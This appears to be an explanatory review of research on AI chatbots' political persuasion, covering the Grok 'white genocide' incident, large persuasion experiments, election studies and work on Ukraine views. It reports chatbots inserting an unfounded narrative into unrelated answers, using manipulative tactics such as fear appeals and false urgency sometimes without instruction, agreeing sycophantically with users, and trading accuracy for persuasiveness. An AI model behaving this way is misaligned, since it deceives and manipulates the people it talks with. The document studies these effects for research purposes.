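# AI persuasion at scale: whether chatbots shift public opinion on war, climate and other countries, and how to measure it

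## What does it mean for chatbots to shift public opinion?

AI persuasion is a change in what people believe, favour or do caused by text an AI system has written, most often in conversation with a chatbot. People sometimes consult chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about politics, and experiments have shown that a chatbot can change one person's mind on a political question. It is much less clear whether chatbots can shift a whole country's opinion of a war, a foreign government or a climate policy.

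In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck got a similar reply after posting a photograph from a dog show and asking whether it was true. The claim of white genocide is unfounded. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, pointed to police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most of the attackers want to steal. Grok's replies did not flatly assert the claim, but one of them, in an answer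 about the name of the broadcaster HBO, mentioned that courts and experts blame ordinary crime and then professed scepticism of "both narratives", which treated a baseless story and its refutation as equally doubtful.

The replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. More than a day later, xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions from then on and to prevent employees from changing them without review. Grok's answers to Fortune's reporters had already blamed its creators, but a chatbot generates explanations of its own behaviour as it does any other text, so the company's statement is better evidence. The investor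 Paul Graham wrote that it would be really bad if widely used AIs were "editorialized on the fly" by the people who control them.

Nobody in these accounts measured whether any readers changed their minds about South Africa, and there is some reason to doubt that many did. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025, a period that includes the episode, and found that Grok's public replies typically reached only small audiences.

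### How a few lines of text can change every answer

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system through which people use it. Developers first run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The resulting model is good at continuing a text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, called this "the statistical trick of predicting the next word" in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

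Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples or reward the outputs that human judges prefer. This shapes its manners, what it refuses, and how readily it takes a side. The operator then adds a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before whatever the user writes, and the model generates its reply from both texts together. The Grok system prompt that xAI published after the May episode included the line, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media."

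Post-training changes a model's weights, which takes work and leaves no written instruction for outsiders to read. A system prompt is plain text that one person can edit at any hour for every user at once. But it is an imprecise way to control a model. Hall said that models do not precisely understand their system prompts, and Golbeck suspected that someone had mistakenly made the South Africa response appear far more often than intended.

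### Four routes to influence

Grok's outburst is an example of an operator telling a chatbot what to argue, but other cases have been less conspicuous. In the summer of 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, according to WUSF (2025). The New York Times then checked for a pattern by asking Grok 41 political questions under each of xAI's past system prompts, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so an owner's instructions do not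 always produce the lean the owner wants. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only as far as the record is complete. The developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for antisemitic replies that July was missing from the prompts it had published.

A chatbot can also lean to one side without anyone asking it to. The slant may come from its training text, which contains far more material in some languages than in others, or from the web pages it looks up while answering. If most writing about a war comes from one side's press, the chatbot's answers could reflect that side's assumptions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, mention a growing concern about "generative engine optimization", in which political actors exploit this by tailoring online material so that chatbots will draw on it.

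Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, works differently because the direction of the shift depends on the user. Post-training that rewards the answers people prefer may also reward agreement, which could strengthen the views users already hold. Suppose one person rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and another rates it at 60. After each spends a month with a chatbot that agrees with them, their ratings are 30 and 70. The gap between them has doubled, but a poll that reports only the average would show no change, because the average is still 50.

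The remaining route does not require the persuaded person to use a chatbot. Campaigners, governments or fraudsters can have an LLM write messages or hold conversations for them and deliver the results by post, text message or social media. The attraction is lower cost, though the estimated saving is modest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The 2026 safety report found little sign of malicious actors actually using AI to manipulate people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

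An audit puts set questions to a chatbot and scores the answers. It can detect an instruction or a slant, since both have to appear in what the chatbot writes. To detect sycophancy, the auditor must also vary who seems to be asking. Outside campaigns leave traces in inboxes and feeds instead.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call both persuasion and the first kind rational persuasion. They define output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.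 Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Many writers add that manipulation is covert, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does, though some philosophers dispute that it must be.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction "is hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a policy is a harder case. It may offer only true and relevant facts, all of which the user can check, but the user cannot check the instruction or which facts the chatbot left out because of it.

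Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics separately from how often it changes people's views. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards. In the experiments on public policy, a second LLM searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other, so the model sometimes used these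 tactics without being told to. On policy questions, the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, and both changed them more often than the cards did. If this holds elsewhere, a ban on manipulative tactics would make chatbots more honest without greatly reducing their influence.

### Whose opinion, and opinion of what

"Opinion" covers several things that can change separately. A belief is a claim a person takes to be true, such as that farm attacks in South Africa have racial motives. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as admitting white South Africans as refugees, which the Trump administration had begun to do in the week of the Grok incident. A vote reflects many attitudes, as well as party loyalty and habit, and an act such as donating money requires giving something up. Someone may stop believing the attacks are racially motivated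 but still support admitting the refugees, or change their mind about admitting them but do nothing about it.

Akbulut and colleagues tested this last gap. After the conversation about a policy, they asked participants for their view of it (a "belief" in the paper's terms, but an attitude as defined above), then whether they would sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaigning group. Participants learned only afterwards that the petition and the group were fictitious. People who had talked with the model were more likely than the card readers to change or strengthen their view, and more likely to sign. Donation rates did not differ significantly across the three experimental conditions.

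A change in a person is also not yet a change in a population. For public opinion to move, many people have to shift in the same direction, and the shift has to outlast the conversation. Five things must happen. A person must use a chatbot, raise the subject, get a slanted answer, accept it, and still hold the new view later. As a rough calculation,

$$\text{average shift} = u \times r \times s \times a \times k$$

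where *u* is the share of people who use a chatbot, *r* the share of those who raise the subject, *s* the share of those who get an answer slanted in a given direction, *a* how far these people move on average (counting the ones who reject the answer as zero), and *k* the fraction of the movement that remains. With invented numbers: if 60% use a chatbot, 10% of them ask about a certain war, half of those get a slanted answer, they move 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and half of that lasts, the country as a whole moves by 0.075 points. If everyone asked about the war, the figure would be 0.75.

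People who fear large effects and people who expect small ones mostly disagree about these quantities. Simon thinks persuasiveness is the easy part, and that the bottlenecks are getting someone's attention and then changing a view they already hold. But several of the factors could grow as people take more of their questions to chatbots, or as operators learn to make chatbots raise a subject unprompted. In May 2025, Grok raised a subject with users who hadn't asked about it, which bypassed *r* altogether and is why people noticed so quickly.

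The formula has two weaknesses. It leaves out conversations between people, in which someone whose opinion has changed may change other people's opinions. Also, *a* has to be the shift in opinion among the people who reach that stage, and they are not a random sample. Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot are the most politically engaged, and such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

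### Points, percentage points and standard deviations

Studies report shifts in different units, and the same shift can look small in one and large in another. For example, ten people might rate their support for an arms shipment from 0 to 100 and answer 20, 25, 30, 42, 47, 53, 58, 70, 75 and 80. If each of them answers 4 points higher after a conversation, the average rises by 4 points. If anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the share of supporters rises by 10 percentage points, from five in ten to six in ten, because the person at 47 moves to 51. If that person had started at 45, the same 4-point shift would have added no supporters.

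The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. For these ten people it is about 20 points, so a shift of 4 points is 0.2 SD. Researchers use SDs to compare studies that asked different questions on different scales. But an SD's size depends on the group. Among people who mostly agree with one another, the SD is smaller, so a 4-point shift would be a larger fraction of it.

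A headline could report the same effect using very different numbers. In a study by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. That was 0.49 of a step on their five-step answer scale, or about 12 points on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100. On a single yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was 21 percentage points.

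### What random assignment establishes

People who talk politics with chatbots differ from people who don't in age, interests and other ways, so simply comparing their opinions doesn't show what effect the chatbot had. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the treatment by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Velez and colleagues could check this because two of their groups used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. At the end, the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.009 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

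A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. In the DeepMind experiments, the comparison group read one-sided cards, so the figures measure a chatbot's advantage over cards. The effect compared with reading nothing could be larger. The measured effect also depends on who takes part. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

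Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, assign them a conversation on a set topic, and question them before and after it. That design sets *u*, *r* and *s* to one and measures *a* well. It also measures *k* if the researchers question people again weeks later. A field experiment randomises some part of people's ordinary use of a product and leaves the rest alone. It usually estimates the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect over everyone assigned to the treatment, including people who never received it.

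## How far can one conversation move a person's views?

In the largest set of experiments on the question, one conversation with a chatbot arguing for a political position moved British adults by an average of 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 attitude scale. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 9.4 points are points on the attitude scale, although the paper calls them percentage points.

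Each participant rated three statements about one issue and explained their view in writing. They then had a text conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position. Afterwards, they rated the statements again. The 707 positions were politically balanced and covered subjects including healthcare, immigration, climate and foreign policy. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. Participants needed to complete only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

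According to the paper's methods section, the study had 42,357 different participants, counted by Prolific account number. The paper's abstract gives 76,977, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000. These higher figures add up the participants in the three experiments, and some people joined more than one.

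People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points, more than the average. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 has little room to move up. Much of the effect did not depend on conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, and talking with the same model added another 2.9. With the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6, so for both models a short text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results are compatible, since a small sample can easily miss a difference of three points.

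### Size, training, instructions and tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. One possible factor is size, which would give an advantage to whoever can afford the largest models. They compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion, measuring size by the amount of computation used to train each one. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. The increase was 1.8 points among the open models, which the researchers had given identical post-training, and 0.3 points among commercial models, with a margin of error that easily included zero.

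Post-training seemed to matter more than computation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. That difference is over twice the gain predicted from a tenfold increase in computation. Post-training is the likely explanation, but the researchers did not control it, and OpenAI does not publish what it changed between the versions.

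The researchers did control their own post-training, and tried two methods. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect on persuasion. The other method used a "reward model", a second LLM trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the open models' 7.3, but only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. With a reward model, a version of Llama small enough to run on modest hardware became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need to use a leading company's model or get round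 its safeguards.

The model's instructions made a similar difference. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to persuade. Moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins with a long period of listening, both did worse than the bare instruction, although political scientists think well of them. This may only show that LLMs are bad at these techniques.

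Personalisation has caused the most public worry, largely because of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that claimed to have targeted voters individually in 2016. In the experiments, personalisation added 0.4 points. The researchers tried giving models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also age, party, education and other details, but no version added more than a point. Even without these details, a chatbot can respond to what the user types, so these figures measure only the added effect of giving it information about the user beforehand.

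To estimate how far a determined operator could shift people's views, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of features was predicted to be most persuasive. Participants in those conversations moved 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed moved 26.1.

### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers propose that most of these differences come from how much information the chatbots gave. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the chatbots' messages. Strategies that produced more claims per conversation were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

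Chatbots were assigned strategies at random, so the differences in persuasion between strategies are causal. But the number of claims was not randomised. A chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident, write longer messages or stay closer to the subject, and any of these could account for some of the persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight strategies was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is quite uncertain.

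A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the paper's threshold for accuracy. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62%. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of nearly seven inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations and about one in an ordinary conversation.

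The evidence leans against the idea that the falsehoods themselves persuaded people. A model pressed for more claims may run out of well-supported ones and start making inaccurate ones. The researchers told one version of Llama to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the version told to use real information. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The Llama test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is also not inevitable. Training on past conversations, which failed to increase persuasion, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion.

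### Candidates in three elections

People tend to have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy details. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of candidates. Before the 2024 US election, they had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, on Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, on Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 and said how they would vote.

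| Election | Gap in preference between the two chatbots' groups (points) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures aren't directly comparable to the 9.4 points in Britain. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who hadn't, while Lin and colleagues compared two groups pushed in opposite directions. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its group by about 1.5 points in the United States and about 5 in Canada and Poland. As in Britain, people who opposed the chatbot's position moved furthest. The chatbot arguing for Harris shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, according to Polskie Radio.

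The same team also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the proposal ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it. Most voters had probably heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Greater familiarity with the candidates could also explain why Americans moved less than Canadians or Poles, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

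In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues tested the role of information more directly by forbidding some chatbots to use facts and evidence. Under this restriction, the gap between the opposing groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

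Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month, which leaves a gap of about one point between the two groups. Polskie Radio reports that the immediate effects were about four times those in earlier experiments on video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

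### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that figures from older advertising experiments come from different people in different settings. In August 2025 they compared chatbots with campaign videos directly, showing some Americans a video of 30 to 60 seconds and giving others a chatbot. One question was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to estimate its effect by adjusting a result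 from an earlier study.

Participants also spent more time with the chatbots. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a minute. For a campaign, a conversation is a better choice than a video if the voter has agreed to have one, but this experiment doesn't show which is better when the campaign has only one minute of the voter's attention.

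Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in November with newer models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The order of the models was the same on both issues.

Their results also show that instructions to use facts do not make every model more persuasive. In the August experiment they used the same fact-based instructions that had worked best in Britain, and found no overall benefit. In November, asking for facts raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When they had an LLM rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations, prominent use of sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Suggesting something concrete for the user to do, such as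 contacting a representative, had the strongest association. Cause and effect are unclear, since a chatbot may suggest action only once the user has started to agree. The two teams may also be measuring different things, because a rating of how prominent the evidence was is not the same as a count of claims.

### Champion debaters, canvassers and the speed of typing

If chatbots have an advantage because they provide more information, a skilled human should struggle to match them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by randomly matching British participants with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions, and the best performers could win prizes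 of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top finishers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

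The AI persuaders averaged about 12.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

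The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers ran another version in which the AI had to keep to the debaters' length and pace. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

This is better evidence about quantity than the earlier correlations, because participants were randomly assigned to the slowed AI. But slowing the AI changed several things at once. Its messages were shorter, participants waited longer for them, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. Their ratings of how much they learned and of argument strength fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling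 understood.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied (0.05).

Some of the AI's advantage came from the medium. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. These rules stopped them from using AI but also slowed them down. The experiment tested typed conversations between strangers, and a canvasser or a friend might be more persuasive in person.

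### From opinions to actions

People can change their rating of an issue without acting any differently. In the DeepMind experiments described earlier, chatbots got more people to sign a petition but had no clear effect on donations. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied behaviour more closely in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They found that chatbots could move people to sign petitions and give money, but that a chatbot's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on what people did. According to the summary by Hackenburg and colleagues in the expert study, information-dense conversations were very effective at changing opinions but less effective at producing political action.

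For their own test of behaviour, the expert study's researchers therefore gave the AI different instructions, telling it to concentrate on what an individual donation achieves. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

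So chatbots can change behaviour as well as survey answers, at least when the behaviour is giving away part of a small windfall moments later. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

### What weakens the effect

Time weakens the effect most reliably. In Britain, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The expert study recontacted people five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of about two points is still surprising after one conversation of about 15 minutes. It also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they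 wanted to hear.

Knowing that the persuader is a machine seems to offer little protection against persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. The expert study also cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, varied how politically biased ChatGPT appeared, then had it try to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages. People who saw it as biased were harder to persuade, even though it was instructed to argue for the consensus among economists and not to invent evidence. A reputation for partisanship may therefore protect people from a slanted chatbot, but it also makes them less willing to accept a correction from an accurate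 one.

Tone may matter as well. In Chen and colleagues' ratings, users' attitudes changed less in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted them more. Each extra step in the rating went with about a third of a step less attitude change on a five-step scale. As with the other tactics, the link may not be causal, because stubborn users may have provoked the rebuttals.

### What paid conversations leave out

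All these participants had agreed to take part in research, and nearly all were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their British sample to match the census on age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. But people who sign up for online studies may also be more willing than others to read several hundred words of argument from a chatbot, and this reweighting can't correct for that. Both Hackenburg teams name attention as a main obstacle outside the laboratory, because the long, dense conversations that persuade best are also the ones people are least likely to have by choice.

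Participants also heard from one side at a time, whereas voters in a campaign hear from several. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with a pro-Trump one. Much of that movement cancelled out across the whole sample. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots and equal access to voters might spend a great deal and barely change the result.

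Access to an audience probably varies much more than persuasiveness does, a point made in the expert study about digital content in general. A chatbot that moves people by 5 points but reaches 2% of voters shifts the national average by 0.1 points. A leaflet that moves people by 0.2 points has the same effect if it reaches half of voters.

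## Can conversations change views of a war or of foreign nations?

There is little direct evidence, because researchers have mostly tested chatbots on domestic politics. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of 12 policy topics, from tax to voting rules, but none of the topics was foreign policy. Some of the 707 British positions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were on foreign policy, but their headline results average over all the positions. We have found no comparable experiment on Israel and Gaza, or on China and Taiwan, and none of the researchers discussed below asked about Iran. Researchers have studied TikTok and views of China, but that work is about a social media feed rather than conversations with a chatbot.

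That leaves one experiment on a specific war and several on related subjects: defence spending, refugees, and chatbots that seem to come from a rival country.

### Moving Americans towards the middle on Ukraine

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could make Americans' views on support for Ukraine less extreme. In December 2024, 811 people said what the next US administration should do, on a seven-step scale from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win (7). The experiment was meant to move people towards the middle answer, which was to keep support at its current level. Walter therefore excluded everyone who chose that answer at the start, although it was the most popular. The results apply only to people who wanted to increase or reduce support.

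Participants then had up to six minutes to talk with GPT-4o. For about half of them, the chatbot argued for the middle answer using fact-checked arguments. It gave reasons to keep helping, such as the aid's small share of the US economy, to people who wanted less support, and reasons for restraint, such as the risk of escalation, to people who wanted more. The other participants talked about Ukraine with a chatbot that did not try to change their minds.

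| Position after the conversation | Moderating chatbot (393 people) | Comparison chatbot (418 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Further from the middle | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Same distance from it | 62.6% | 84.2% |

On average, the moderating chatbot brought people 0.39 of a step closer to the middle than the comparison chatbot did, or about 6.5 points on a 0–100 scale. Walter's abstract describes this as a reduction in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, which doesn't match the 23.7-point difference in the share of people who moved closer. The abstract probably means 20% of the starting distance from the middle. Everyone began between one and three steps away, and if the average was about two steps, 0.39 of a step is roughly 20% of that.

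Among people who talked with the moderating chatbot, liberals' average score fell from 4.70 to 4.53 and conservatives' rose from 2.84 to 2.95, which narrowed the gap by 15%. Because these shifts mostly cancel out, a poll of average support for Ukraine would barely have registered them. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change some people's views on aid in a war, but it didn't test how far one could move a whole group in one direction.

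### A comparison chatbot that took the user's side

The comparison chatbot was instructed to make participants feel validated and leave them more confident in the opinion they already had, although Walter calls it neutral. The introduction to Walter's September 2025 draft described it more accurately, as a chatbot that "confirms participants' existing views". Walter wanted both groups to spend the same time discussing Ukraine with a chatbot, so that only the persuasion would differ, but reinforcing someone's opinion is also an attempt to influence them. The difference of 0.39 of a step is therefore between a moderating chatbot and a reinforcing one, and it could be larger than the effect of the moderating chatbot alone.

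There is little sign that the reinforcing chatbot pushed people towards the ends of the scale. Slightly more of its users moved towards the middle than away from it, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was almost unchanged, at 1.80 steps before and 1.84 after. However, participants who began at 1 or 7 had no room to move further out, so the scale would have missed any hardening of their views.

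The reinforcing chatbot may also have stopped people from drifting towards the middle of the scale. People's answers to the same question vary a little each time. Someone who usually favours the middle may have chosen 5 on the day of the experiment, and would tend to return to 4 if asked again. Because Walter had excluded everyone who started at 4, nobody could drift outwards from the middle. A chatbot that had just given people reasons for choosing 5 could have kept them there.

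As an invented example, suppose that people left alone would drift inwards by 0.10 of a step, that the moderating chatbot moved them inwards by 0.40, and that the reinforcing chatbot moved them inwards by only 0.01. The measured effect would be 0.39, although the moderating chatbot had added only 0.30 to the drift. The experiment could have measured the actual drift by including a third group that talked about something unrelated.

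A similar experiment did have such a group. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,035 Americans about US involvement in the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Most participants then discussed whichever issue they held the most extreme view on, with a chatbot that argued against them. The rest talked about firefighters. Across two experiments, the opposing chatbots made views less extreme by 0.27 or 0.28 SD, depending on their manner, whereas Walter's effect was about 0.42 SD. (Both figures appear to use the spread of people's changes rather than the spread of their answers, so they can't be compared directly with the SDs in earlier sections.)

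Walter's comparison chatbot may have inflated the estimate, which would explain the smaller effect. But Hruschka and Appel also used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and their main results combine all four issues, so the result for Ukraine may have differed from the rest. In the first of their two experiments, changes in extremity did not differ significantly between the groups.

Participants enjoyed and trusted Walter's moderating chatbot less than the reinforcing one, although they reported learning more from the moderating one. People in an experiment have to talk with the chatbot they are given, but elsewhere they could choose one that agrees with them about the war.

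### A month later

Walter contacted the same people again about 29 days after the first survey, using a different researcher account, a new layout and unrelated extra questions so they would not connect the two surveys. About 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Those who returned had shown almost the same immediate effect as the full sample, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result. Disguising the second survey also makes it less likely that people repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent or to please the researcher.

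The follow-up took place in January 2025, when the US administration changed. Both groups lived through the same news, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the middle of the scale was "the current level of support", which depends on government policy at the time. Anyone repeating this experiment over a longer period would need to ask about specific policies, such as sending a particular weapon.

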